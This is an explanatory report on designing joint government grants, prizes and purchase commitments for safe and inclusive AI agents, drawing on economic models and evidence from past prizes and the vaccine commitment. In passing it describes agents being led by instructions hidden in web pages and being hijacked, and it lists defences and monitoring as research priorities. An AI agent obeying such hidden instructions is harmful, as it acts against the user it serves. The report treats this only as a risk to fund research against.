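# Joint government funding for safe and inclusive AI agents: designing grants and challenge funds, and the evidence on whether they work

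## Why governments might pay jointly for safe and inclusive AI agents

In joint government funding for AI agents, two or more governments put money into one programme, which pays for research on agents or for applications that use them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot can recommend a restaurant, but an agent asked to get nut-free food for four by seven o'clock can search delivery sites, compare menus, fill a basket and pay. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists food ordering among the early agent products on the market. No agreed line separates agents from other software, and CSET considers a system more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, and the more it plans, adapts and acts for itself.

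Agents are useful because they can act, but this also makes them harder to keep safe. An agent that buys dinner can spend money on the wrong order, or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a restaurant's web page.

Governments can pay for work on such systems in several ways. A grant pays a selected team for work it has proposed, whether or not the work succeeds. A challenge fund sets a problem, invites open competition and gives grants to the best proposals. A prize is paid after the work is done, to whoever best meets a published target. All of these should be judged by their additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the money. If a company would have built the dinner agent anyway, a grant for it has zero additionality, however good the agent is.

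### Where private money falls short

A joint fund can pay for research on agent safety, applications built to be safe, and applications for people whom the market serves badly. Private funders may underfund all three, but for different reasons that call for different remedies.

A company that works out how to stop agents from obeying hidden instructions bears the whole cost of the research, but its rivals can get the result for very little once it publishes the method or its staff change jobs. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that exploratory safety research is especially prone to spillovers because its costs are fixed and come early, while its results are ideas, which are easy to copy. The argument does not cover all safety research. Companies have steadily refined the standard method of training models on human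 feedback, for example, because this also improves their products. Trout infers from economic theory that companies do too little exploratory research, and does not measure the shortfall.

Applications can harm third parties. Suppose the dinner agent books tables at five restaurants and cancels four at the last minute. The customer and the company that sold the agent are happy, but the restaurants lose money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a typical market failure, in which companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing harm from AI because much of it would fall on outsiders. Competition weakens that incentive further, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

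The standard remedy for harm that falls on outsiders, however, is to make the company pay for it, through liability, regulation or, as Trout proposes, compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. A grant makes the public pay for precautions that the company arguably had a duty to take anyway. Grants are easier to defend where nobody yet knows what a safe agent for a given job looks like, because a regulator would not know what to require.

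Some users cannot pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Suppose a company would have to spend €1 million to make an agent that fills in benefit claims work well in a minority language, and the 200,000 people who need it could afford €2 each. The company would lose €600,000, even if the agent saved each of those people a day of queuing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that adoption of generative AI correlates strongly with a country's GDP per head. Income does not fully explain adoption, since the United States ranks only 24th, at 28.3% of its population, while Singapore reaches 61%. Private investment in AI is far more concentrated than its use. American companies received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion invested in 2025, about 83%.

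An inclusive fund is designed so that people with little money, access or influence share in the benefits and in the decisions. The case for it is partly about fairness rather than efficiency, so a government that accepts that case should check who benefited as well as how large the total benefit was.

### Why a government acting alone holds back

The reasons so far explain why a public body might pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for several governments to pay together, based on the idea of a public good. A public good is available to everyone, and one party can use it without leaving less for the others. A stable climate is the usual example. Countries, companies and research institutions can all benefit from safety work that someone else has financed, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay.

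For example, a set of safety tests for agents might cost 12 units and be worth 5 units to each of four governments. Governments that pay split the cost equally, and those that don't pay can still use the tests.

| Governments that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each one that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | (nobody stays out) |

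Suppose a project costs 12 and is worth 5 to each of four governments, or 20 in total. No government would fund it alone, because it would spend 12 to get 5. If all four split the cost, each pays 3 and gains 2 overall.

The problem is in the row with three payers. Three governments would still do better by going ahead than by giving up, so the fourth can stay out, pay nothing and receive 5. If two stay out, the other two would lose money by going ahead, and the project fails. Each government could promise to pay only if all the others do. That would remove the reward for staying out, but only if the others believed the promise, and they can all see that three governments would be tempted to go ahead without the fourth.

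Real cases are less symmetrical. A government that valued the tests at 15 would buy them by itself, and the other three would get them free. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They think great powers may sometimes be in that position on AI safety. In those cases, joint payment shares the bill more fairly but does not change whether the work happens. They also warn that great powers acting separately could fuel a race with one another.

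The free-rider argument is strongest for research and weakest for applications. A published method for catching a hijacked agent is about as useful in Kenya as in Canada. An agent that helps people fill in the Canadian tax form is very useful to Canada but almost useless to anyone else, so Canada should pay for it. Joint funding makes sense only for the parts of such a project that other countries can use, which are the tests, the open software, the language data and the record of what went wrong.

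### Who pays in 2026

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) maps the funders across the G7 countries and the European Union. The Forum, which brings governments, companies and charities together, drew up the map with the French safety centre CeSIA. The map covers the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, so it would not include funding for agents in farming or health care.

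| Place | What existed by July 2026 | Money for outside researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, with one of the most developed public grant portfolios in AI safety | Yes, and several schemes accept applicants from abroad |
| Canada | A research council and the signals-intelligence agency co-fund publishable work on robust, secure and safe AI; the national safety institute has a research programme of about C$27 million | Yes, in projects worth several million dollars each |
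| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, some of them in classified settings | Not from the centre; chiefly from the National Science Foundation, under budget pressure |
| Germany | A first call on AI and IT security in 2024; plans for an AI security institute since June 2026 | Through the call; not so far from the institute |
| France | INESIA, a national evaluation institute launched in January 2025 | Not yet specified |
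| Italy | Up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity under a 2025 law | No; it reaches companies as venture capital |
| Japan | AI safety institute that runs evaluations and adversarial tests | No |
| European Union | Action plan of July 2026, with research support and a Grand Challenge on repairing software flaws with AI | Promised, but not clearly for independent research |

Several of these governments have built the capacity to test models but have no budget for anyone outside government to study them. Britain is the main exception, and its Alignment Project is the first pooled international fund of its kind, according to the Forum. The Common Good Cyber Fund also combines money from the foreign ministries of Britain, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia with money from an American philanthropy. It expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026 to non-profit organisations working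 on cybersecurity, rather than to research on agents.

Private donors funded this field before governments did and still provide much of its money. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had made about $330 million in AI-risk grants by 2023 and expected to spend about $40 million through a single 2025 call for technical safety research. Longview Philanthropy in Britain had directed more than $204 million to reducing AI risk by June 2026. Depending on so few donors makes the field fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a research fund it financed collapsed too. The fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and its grantees suddenly lost their support. Besides the free-rider problem, governments therefore have another reason to pay jointly, which is that a fund with several funders can survive the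 loss of one.

The Forum estimates that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, roughly $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security. According to its notes, the Forum divided global AI investment "of the order of hundreds of billions of dollars", which it takes from Stanford HAI's index, by philanthropic funding of about $200 million. These figures do not quite match the ratio, since 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $344.66 billion and total corporate investment at $581.69 billion, which would give ratios of about 1,700 to 1 and 2,900 to 1.

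Those larger ratios are also wrong. The corporate total covers AI companies of every sort and includes mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company but may not pay for any new research. The $200 million counts only donors' money. It leaves out the British and Canadian grants, the budgets of the national safety institutes, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could well be the largest item of all. The ratios show that philanthropy is tiny beside the industry, but they don't measure how much the world spends on making AI safe and would be a poor basis for setting the size of a fund.

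The Forum's case rests more on how research is funded than on the ratio. It sees the main constraint as funding calls that each belong to one discipline and one funder, which leaves work between fields with no obvious source of funding. This is an argument for governments to coordinate, which they could do without spending more.

### What researchers want funders to buy

More than a hundred researchers from thirteen countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Among its requests, the Paris Peace Forum picks out the monitoring of coordinated misuse across deployed agents. The rest of the agenda on agents is specific enough to work as a shopping list:

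- ways of confining an agent so that its mistakes stay contained
- benchmarks that predict how reliable an agent will be outside the laboratory
- defences against hidden instructions
- tools for watching an agent as it runs and stepping in
- adversarial tests of several agents working together
- infrastructure for identifying agents, so that people can trace what they did

The contributors describe some of this work as an area of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by sharing. Such work suits a joint fund well. One example is common protocols for how agents identify themselves and communicate, which are of little use until most of the industry adopts them.

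They also concede that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. This is a reason not to spend a whole fund on research. Some of the money might prevent more harm if it paid for a hospital or a town council to adopt safeguards that researchers already understand.

Inria, France's national computing research institute, wrote a paper on AI agents for the country's 2026 G7 presidency. Inria (2026) reports that the G7's working group on digital policy discussed the paper, which followed five workshops with more than 80 participants from all the member countries. *Agentic AI* (Inria, 2026) lists nine recommendations in order of urgency, with research funding third. Inria wants "agile" funding mechanisms and short-term grants because it thinks nobody can be sure which lines of agent research will succeed. It also wants researchers to have access to state-of-the-art tools.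 The research gaps it names that such grants could fill include how errors spread through a chain of agents, how to detect that an agent has drifted from its objective, and how to explain the behaviour of systems with long memories.

However, Inria's top recommendation is sovereignty, and it suggests that decision-makers invest in domestic agents at every level, from the underlying models to the data infrastructure. If seven governments all followed this advice, they would pay for much the same thing seven times. None of the paper's nine recommendations is for a joint fund. Inria supports quick public grants for research on agents but does not say who should pay for them.

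### Would companies do the work anyway?

Taxpayers probably should not pay for much of the safety work on AI, because AI companies have the money, staff and models to do it themselves.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how an AI provider and its client firms invest in safety. The provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. It decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then adds its own safety training before competing for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, *b* is how much the remaining accidents cost it, and β is how fast extra data reduces them. The cost that would remain with perfect training is *a*.

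A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competing firms therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, though this may still be too little for society. The provider of the general model they build on may spend too little, because its safety training helps every firm but it recovers only part of that gain through fees. If that is right, public money does more good when spent on general models that many products share than on finishing any one product. Tsoy's result is theoretical and covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, not catastrophic risks.

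Trout is more pessimistic about rare disasters than about frequent failures. Trout argues that companies fix frequent failures because doing so wins customers, but preventing a disaster that may never happen gives them no such advantage, especially if they are start-ups that need revenue this year. As evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer of them wanted "much more" when the examples included everyday problems like biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey is suggestive, but what experts want is weak evidence of what companies spend.

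Kraprayoon (2025) makes a similar distinction for agents in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo urging the US government to fund such work. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service, but they are less likely to study what happens when many agents from different companies interact, because the failures arise from the whole system and it is unclear who would be liable.

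So the objection holds for some topics but not others, and a fund has to assess each one separately. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) offers a method that a fund might start with. It sorts companies' published safety papers by topic and considers which topics the companies' incentives favour. The paper adds that a gap alone does not justify a grant. Funders should also consider whether the approach is promising, whether it could do harm, and whether they are the right institution to pay for it. Any such map goes out of date quickly, so a fund would need to update it before each call for proposals.

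### Could subsidies speed up risky deployment?

The opposite worry is that public funding will lead people to build more agents, sooner, with whatever faults those agents have.

Even money for safety research can have this effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes, for example, that making a model more truthful can also make it more capable in general, and so bring other risks closer. It proposes that researchers report gains in capability alongside gains in safety, so that funders can see whether total risk went down. Blomquist and colleagues point out that sharing a safety advance may also mean sharing a capability with military uses, which will make some governments reluctant to pool anything.

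Theory gives mixed support for subsidising developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effect of a government making computing power cheaper for competing developers. In the model, safety can rise or fall, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster with extra computing power. Subsidising a developer who is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. A fund that chooses developers based on modest differences in a safety score therefore risks doing harm.

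*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a model to suggest when incentives matter most. Careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones, but run a risk *p* of a disaster or setback. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), carefulness becomes the norm without incentives. If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and that threshold, developers would all be better off careful, but competition makes them all careless. With *s* = 1.5, this range runs from about 33% to 78%. Rewarding careful developers could help within the range. Above it, the reward would be wasted, at least in this very simple model of the industry.

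The standard reply to the objection is that funders should be selective. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes "differential technological development", which means advancing technologies that reduce risk, such as AI for cyberdefence, ahead of those that add to it. A fund that followed this principle would favour agents that find and repair software flaws over agents that merely do more things.

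The case for a grant depends largely on what would happen without it. In Inria's consultation of 30 companies across the G7, 83.3% of respondents expressed a "very strong" intention to explore or invest in agents. Companies will deploy ordinary business agents with or without grants, so public money that only makes those agents safer reduces risk while adding little deployment. But an agent for people whom no company serves exists only because of the grant, and so does any harm it causes. That harm falls on the people least able to recover from a wrong benefit claim or an emptied account. The projects with the best claim to public money therefore need the most testing before anyone relies on them.

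## Choosing between grants, prizes and purchase commitments

Grants, prizes and purchase commitments differ in when the government pays and what it pays for. A grant pays for effort, a prize for a result, and a purchase commitment for use. In a purchase commitment, the funder makes a binding promise, before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set standard. Economists often call this an advance market commitment.

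### How the money moves

With a grant, the funder invites proposals, picks some of them and pays the chosen teams in advance or in instalments. If the work fails, the public loses the money. The funder needs to recognise a promising proposal but doesn't need to know what a solution looks like, and a team with no savings can take part. A challenge fund works the same way, except that the funder names the problem first. The main weakness is that applicants usually know more than the funder about their own chances, and a team that privately gives its idea a one in ten chance of success still has good reason to apply.

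With a prize, the funder publishes a target and a way of testing for it. Teams work at their own expense, and the funder pays only if judges find that an entry meets the target. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes a case from 1877, when the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn. After a field trial, the judges decided that none of the machines was good enough, so the Society kept the medal until the next year, when an improved machine won it. A prize protects the funder in this way only if the funder can describe success in advance, and only teams with money or backers can work for months unpaid.

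With a purchase commitment, the funder publishes a standard, a price and a quantity. Companies develop the product and build the means to supply it, an independent body checks it against the standard, and the funder pays a subsidy on each unit that buyers order. Companies wait longer for their money than they would with a grant or prize, and they need more capital. The funder has to set a price years ahead for a product that does not yet exist, but it pays nothing if the product passes the test and nobody orders it.

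The agent in the earlier example, which fills in benefit claims in a minority language, costs €1 million to develop and has 200,000 users who can pay €2 each. If there is a one in five chance that it never works well enough to release, the developer can expect €320,000 from users and needs a grant of €680,000 to break even. Under a purchase commitment, the government pays only if the agent works, so the subsidy has to be €850,000, or €4.25 a user. Since the government pays this only four times in five, the average cost is again €680,000.

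The two instruments therefore cost the same on average, but they attract different applicants. A developer that secretly expects to fail will choose the grant over the purchase commitment, and so will a capable charity that cannot borrow €1 million.

### Who enters a prize contest

A team that cares only about money should enter a contest if its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is more than the cost of entering. If the prize is £5 million and an entry costs £0.4 million, the break-even chance is 8%. A team with a 1 in 10 chance can expect £0.5 million and would enter, while a team with a 1 in 20 chance can expect only £0.25 million and would not. If all the teams were equally good, entering would be worthwhile for at most twelve of them.

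Funders can change this calculation by holding two rounds and paying finalists as soon as they are chosen. Suppose the first round costs each team £0.1 million and the final costs the remaining £0.3 million. The funder picks five finalists, pays each £0.3 million up front, and keeps £3.5 million for the winner. The weaker team has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching the final and a 1 in 5 chance of winning it, so its overall chance is still 1 in 20.

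| For the team with a 1 in 20 chance | One round | Two rounds, finalists paid early |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income | £0.25m | £0.075m as a finalist + £0.175m as the winner = £0.25m |
| Expected cost | £0.4m | £0.1m + a quarter of £0.3m = £0.175m |
| Expected gain or loss | −£0.15m | +£0.075m |
| Most it can lose | £0.4m | £0.1m |

The team's expected income is the same in both contests, but it now enters because it no longer has to pay for a final that it probably won't reach. With the early payment, it also never needs more than £0.1 million of its own money, which matters more to a university group or a charity than to a large company. But the funder has to spend £1.5 million even if every finalist misses the target, so that part of the prize works like a grant.

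### What prizes have achieved

Teams often enter contests that, by this calculation, are not worth entering. For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) observed events, interviewed teams and organisers, and ran surveys at the Progressive Automotive X Prize, a privately sponsored contest that offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize money. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Entrants said they wanted publicity, new markets and fun, and for many of them winning was not a significant motive.

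The contest also shows the advantage of setting a goal and leaving the method open. Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE* reported that half the purse went to a very light car with an ethanol-powered combustion engine. Most grant committees looking for a clean vehicle would probably not have picked that design.

But the organisers had trouble with their own rules. They planned one class of vehicle and one race, and ended up with two classes and two extra races. Murray's team found that running a prize is itself expensive, and Murray complains that governments "think that prizes come for free". The study shows a prize can attract a lot of private money, but without a comparison group we can't know how many of those cars someone would have built anyway.

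Brunt and colleagues have better evidence on that question, though it comes from a private society's contests for farm machinery. They collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Royal Agricultural Society's shows between 1839 and 1939, and matched them to British patents. The Society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, in which case patents would have risen without any prize. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle, from tillage to harvesting to preparing crops for market, so the timing of a prize in those years did not depend on what inventors were about to produce.

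In the rotation years, each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in its field in the year of the show, and with 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that those patents were valuable. Doubling the cash on offer raised patents by less than 1%. The cash covered, on average, only about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and winners seem to have valued the Society's endorsement more because they could advertise it. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes attracted 23% more entrants, but making each prize bigger did not attract more.

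I would not rely on the exact percentages. The study found no statistically significant effect on patents over the full hundred years, and the 18% figure weakens once the analysis accounts for cash prizes offered at the same time. Some inventors may also have held back finished machines until their category came up. The 2011 working paper concludes that inventors switching from other fields cannot explain the increase, but the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), says that switching partly explains it. Still, the study gives a joint fund some reason to run a predictable series of modest contests with respected judges before it tries one very large prize. Buyers of AI agents, like Victorian farmers, often can't judge a product for themselves, so a trusted certificate could be very valuable to the winner.

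Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is more sceptical. She surveys data on inventors and exhibitions in Britain, France and the United States, and argues that the famous success stories are misleading and that prize systems had flaws that may be inherent in any reward set outside the market. In one of those stories, the British government offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way of measuring longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed part of the money until 1773. A team that fears similar treatment has reason to value a prize at less than the advertised amount when deciding whether to enter.

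Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, acknowledges that evidence on their causal impact and additionality "is still emerging", partly because every prize is different. The evidence on research grants is stronger because economists can compare applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cut-off.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In the main example of a joint purchase commitment, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to get vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, to children in poor countries. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each.

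The donors wanted to solve a hold-up problem. A company has to build its factory before it sells any vaccine, and once the factory exists, buyers can push the price down towards what each dose costs to make. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this as a bargain in which the company keeps a share β of the gains from trade. If capacity costs κ a unit, the company builds as if it cost κ/β. When β is one half, the company acts as if capacity cost twice as much, so it builds too small a factory or none at all.

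Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* sets out the price formula. Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, expected those countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 50 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the company got $7 a dose at the start and then had to supply the rest at $3.50 or less.

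Linking the money to promised supply was an important late change to the design. The original plan was to pay a flat subsidy on each dose until the money ran out. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, if the fund earns interest, this gives a sole supplier no incentive to build a bigger factory, because a supplier with a small factory can also collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

In an earlier paper, *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer and colleagues report that the pneumococcal vaccine programme immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Those figures measure the effect of the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual for the commitment itself, since nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without it. The best comparison they have is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported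 over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

This is a comparison with one other vaccine, and the three economists had helped design the programme they were assessing. I think the comparison makes some effect on the roll-out likely, but it doesn't establish how large that effect was.

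*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is much more critical. MSF points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries lacked an affordable supply rather than research. Pfizer and GSK, whose vaccines were already well advanced, received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country, was awarded $75 million. MSF also argues that the donors set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make.

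Kremer and colleagues reply that the cost of making a dose is the wrong test. A company may refuse a price that covers production, for instance because richer countries would then demand the same price. Losing a supplier would also be far worse than overpaying one. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that the companies would walk away. They concede that both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less from the start.

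Gavi's final evaluation, which used three other vaccines for comparison, settles part of the dispute. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in development. Supply grew after shortages in the first three or four years, and this growth probably raised coverage, although demand might have been strong anyway. Price competition was weak.

The best-supported benefit of the vaccine commitment was therefore the extra factory capacity and roll-out it produced. A fund for AI agents mostly doesn't need this benefit, because developers can usually rent more of the computing power that agents run on and don't need to build a plant for each product.

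The case for using a purchase commitment to pay for research on a product that is still far off rests on theory. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, the fund has to be at least (*R* − π)/β, where *R* is the cost of the research, π is the profit the company would make without the commitment, and β is the share of the subsidy the company keeps after bargaining over the price. If the research costs €10 million, the company would earn €4 million anyway, and it keeps half of the subsidy, the fund has to be at least €12 million to cover the €6 million gap.

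Requiring the buyer to pay a small part of the price is one feature that does carry over well. Kremer and colleagues propose it as a "kill switch" for products that meet the specification but turn out to be useless. An agent can pass every published test and still be so slow or confusing that people give up on it. If a benefits office has to put in some of its own money for each claim, it will stop ordering such an agent, and the subsidy will stop too.

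### Could a prize speed up a dangerous race?

Prizes reward people for reaching a goal, sometimes for reaching it first, and governments may be especially reluctant to encourage this with advanced AI. Gan (2026) models the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The prize in the model is commercial leadership of the AI industry, not public money, so applying its results to government prizes requires some care.

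Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Slowing down lowers the risk, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. A company will accept another month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard by at least

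*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest. Companies that chose one pace together would accept the delay for a cut of just 0.25%.

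| | Time to reach AI that outperforms top human experts | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize ignores who arrives first | 55 months | 12% |
| One common pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the companies spend half their computing power on research. These choices partly build the contest's large role into the model. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace. If the model first makes each company count the full danger of its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap.

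A public prize of a few million pounds would be worth very little compared with leading the AI industry, so I doubt it would change how fast the largest companies move. The model is more useful for deciding how to write a prize's rules. Paying the best entry on a fixed date, rather than the first team to pass a test, removes the reward for finishing early, though teams may still cut corners as the date approaches.

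Grants for safety research have the same problem. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept to the same speed. But they speed up because going fast has become less dangerous, so the risk falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, but a fund that ignored this response would overestimate how much its grants reduced the risk.

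Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Requiring prizewinners to publish everything might not have this effect because, as Gan acknowledges, real publication is late and incomplete. It also reaches foreign rivals. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018) observe in *A theory of grand innovation prizes* that large prizes usually let winners seek patents as well. A team that has to give up patent income will want a bigger prize, and governments that pool money to get something they can all use may have to pay the difference.

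### Matching the instrument to the problem

The choice between grants, prizes and purchase commitments depends mostly on whether the funder can write a fair test today and whether the people best placed to do the work can afford to wait for their money.

Developing a theory of how AI agents from different companies cooperate, or fail to, suits a grant better than a prize or purchase commitment, because judges can't define success in advance and nobody is waiting to buy the result. Building an agent that repairs software suits a prize better, because organisers can plant known flaws in a program, then check that the agent has removed them and that the program still works. The United States did this in its AI Cyber Challenge.

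The benefits adviser falls in between. A funder can test whether its answers are correct more easily than whether a worried claimant will trust it. The people who know the language may work for a small charity. It makes sense to give them a grant for the language data and a first version, then subsidise each claim the finished agent handles. The country whose claimants benefit should pay the subsidy, rather than the joint fund.

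| Problem | Can the funder write the test now? | Can likely teams wait for payment? | Instrument | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of how agents cooperate | No | No, mostly university researchers | Grants to several teams with different approaches | A precise conjecture that a computer can check, which would suit a small prize |
| An agent that repairs software | Yes, with planted flaws and working programs | Companies can, universities often can't | A prize judged on a fixed date, with finalists paid early | Good products already on sale, in which case the fund could buy them for open-source projects that can't pay |
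| A benefits adviser in a minority language | Partly: accuracy yes, usefulness no | Rarely | A grant for the data and first version, then a purchase commitment per claim, with the benefits office paying a share | A company with a working adviser in another language, which might need only the commitment |

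## Pooling money from several governments

Governments that fund research together must decide whether one country's money may go to another country's researchers. A fund that allows this can pay for the best proposals it receives, but most joint programmes in Europe forbid it.

### Four arrangements

In a common pot, the governments give their money to a central office, which pays for the best projects wherever the applicants are based. In a virtual common pot, they hold one competition with one ranking, but each country pays only for its own applicants. With a lead agency, one country's funding body runs the competition, and the others agree in advance to accept its choices and pay for their own researchers' share. With parallel national calls, the governments agree on a topic and a timetable, then each holds its own competition.

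| | Who selects | Who signs with the winning team | Whose law applies | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | One panel | The central office | Usually that of the office's host country | One ownership clause covers every team |
| Virtual common pot | One panel, within each country's budget | Each country's agency, with its own researchers | Each country's own | Depends on each national contract |
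| Lead agency | The lead agency's panel | Usually each country's agency, with its own researchers | The lead's rules for selection, each country's own for the money | Depends on each national contract |
| Parallel national calls | A separate panel in each country | Each country's agency | Each country's own | Depends on each national contract |

Separate contracts can leave a government without the right to use everything a joint project produces. Suppose a Canadian and a British university together write a tool that stops hijacked agents, and only the British contract gives its government a free licence to use the results. The British government can then use only the part of the tool that the British university wrote. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on one licence clause before the competition opens and copying it into every national contract.

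In a virtual common pot, each national agency pays its own researchers and monitors their work. ERA-LEARN, an EU-funded service that advises research partnerships, warns that a delay in paying one member of a team might delay the whole project. In a common pot, a central secretariat handles payment and monitoring for all the researchers.

Parallel calls are the easiest to set up, because no government gives up any control. They work well when each country needs its own version of something, such as the benefits adviser in a minority language, but poorly for international teams, which have to win in every country. If two countries each fund one proposal in five and their panels decide independently, a joint team has only a 4% chance of winning both grants. Real panels would agree more often, since they would be reading the same proposal, but a single refusal can still stop the project. A lead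 agency removes this problem, provided the other governments trust one country's reviewers to choose.

### What a virtual common pot costs

Suppose countries A, B and C each pay £3 million towards research on agent safety, and every project costs £1 million. The nine best proposals include six from A, two from B and one from C. A common pot funds all nine. In a virtual common pot, each country pays only for its own projects, so A funds its three best and the other three get nothing. B and C spend their remaining £1 million and £2 million on lower-ranked projects of their own.

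Country C may well prefer this, because in the common pot it pays £3 million but only £1 million is spent at home, and its ministers have to explain to voters where the rest went. European officials call the demand for a fair national return *juste retour*.

To see how the interests differ, suppose each project brings its home country an extra £0.4 million in jobs and trained staff. Suppose also that each lower-ranked project's findings are worth £0.2 million less to each of the three governments than those of the project it replaces.

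| Effect of moving from a common pot to a virtual one | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in projects at home | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| Value of that change | −£1.2m | +£0.4m | +£0.8m |
| Loss from weaker findings | −£0.6m | −£0.6m | −£0.6m |
| Total | −£1.8m | −£0.2m | +£0.2m |

Together the three governments lose £1.8 million, but C gains a little and can refuse to join a common pot. A may then accept the virtual pot so that C will join. A can still use the findings of six projects it did not pay for, which is a gain if B and C would not have funded that work otherwise.

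*Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) gives two more reasons for caution about common pots. A government might free-ride by cutting its own research budget and relying on its partners' contributions. Some countries would also have to change their laws before they could pay into a single international budget. The paper cites a 2012 estimate that 80% of Europe's joint programming initiatives used virtual common pots.

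Virtual pots cause more waste when proposals come from international teams, as European ones usually do. Hünermund and Licht illustrate this with four countries that can each pay for two grants. The best proposal needs two grants from country B and one from A, which uses up B's budget. The second-best proposal, with partners in B and C, then fails because B has no money left, even though C could still pay its part. The fund supports the first, third and fifth proposals in the ranking, whereas a common pot would have supported the top three. But the common pot would have given nothing to researchers in the fourth country, D, which paid as much as the others.

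### Evidence from Eurostars

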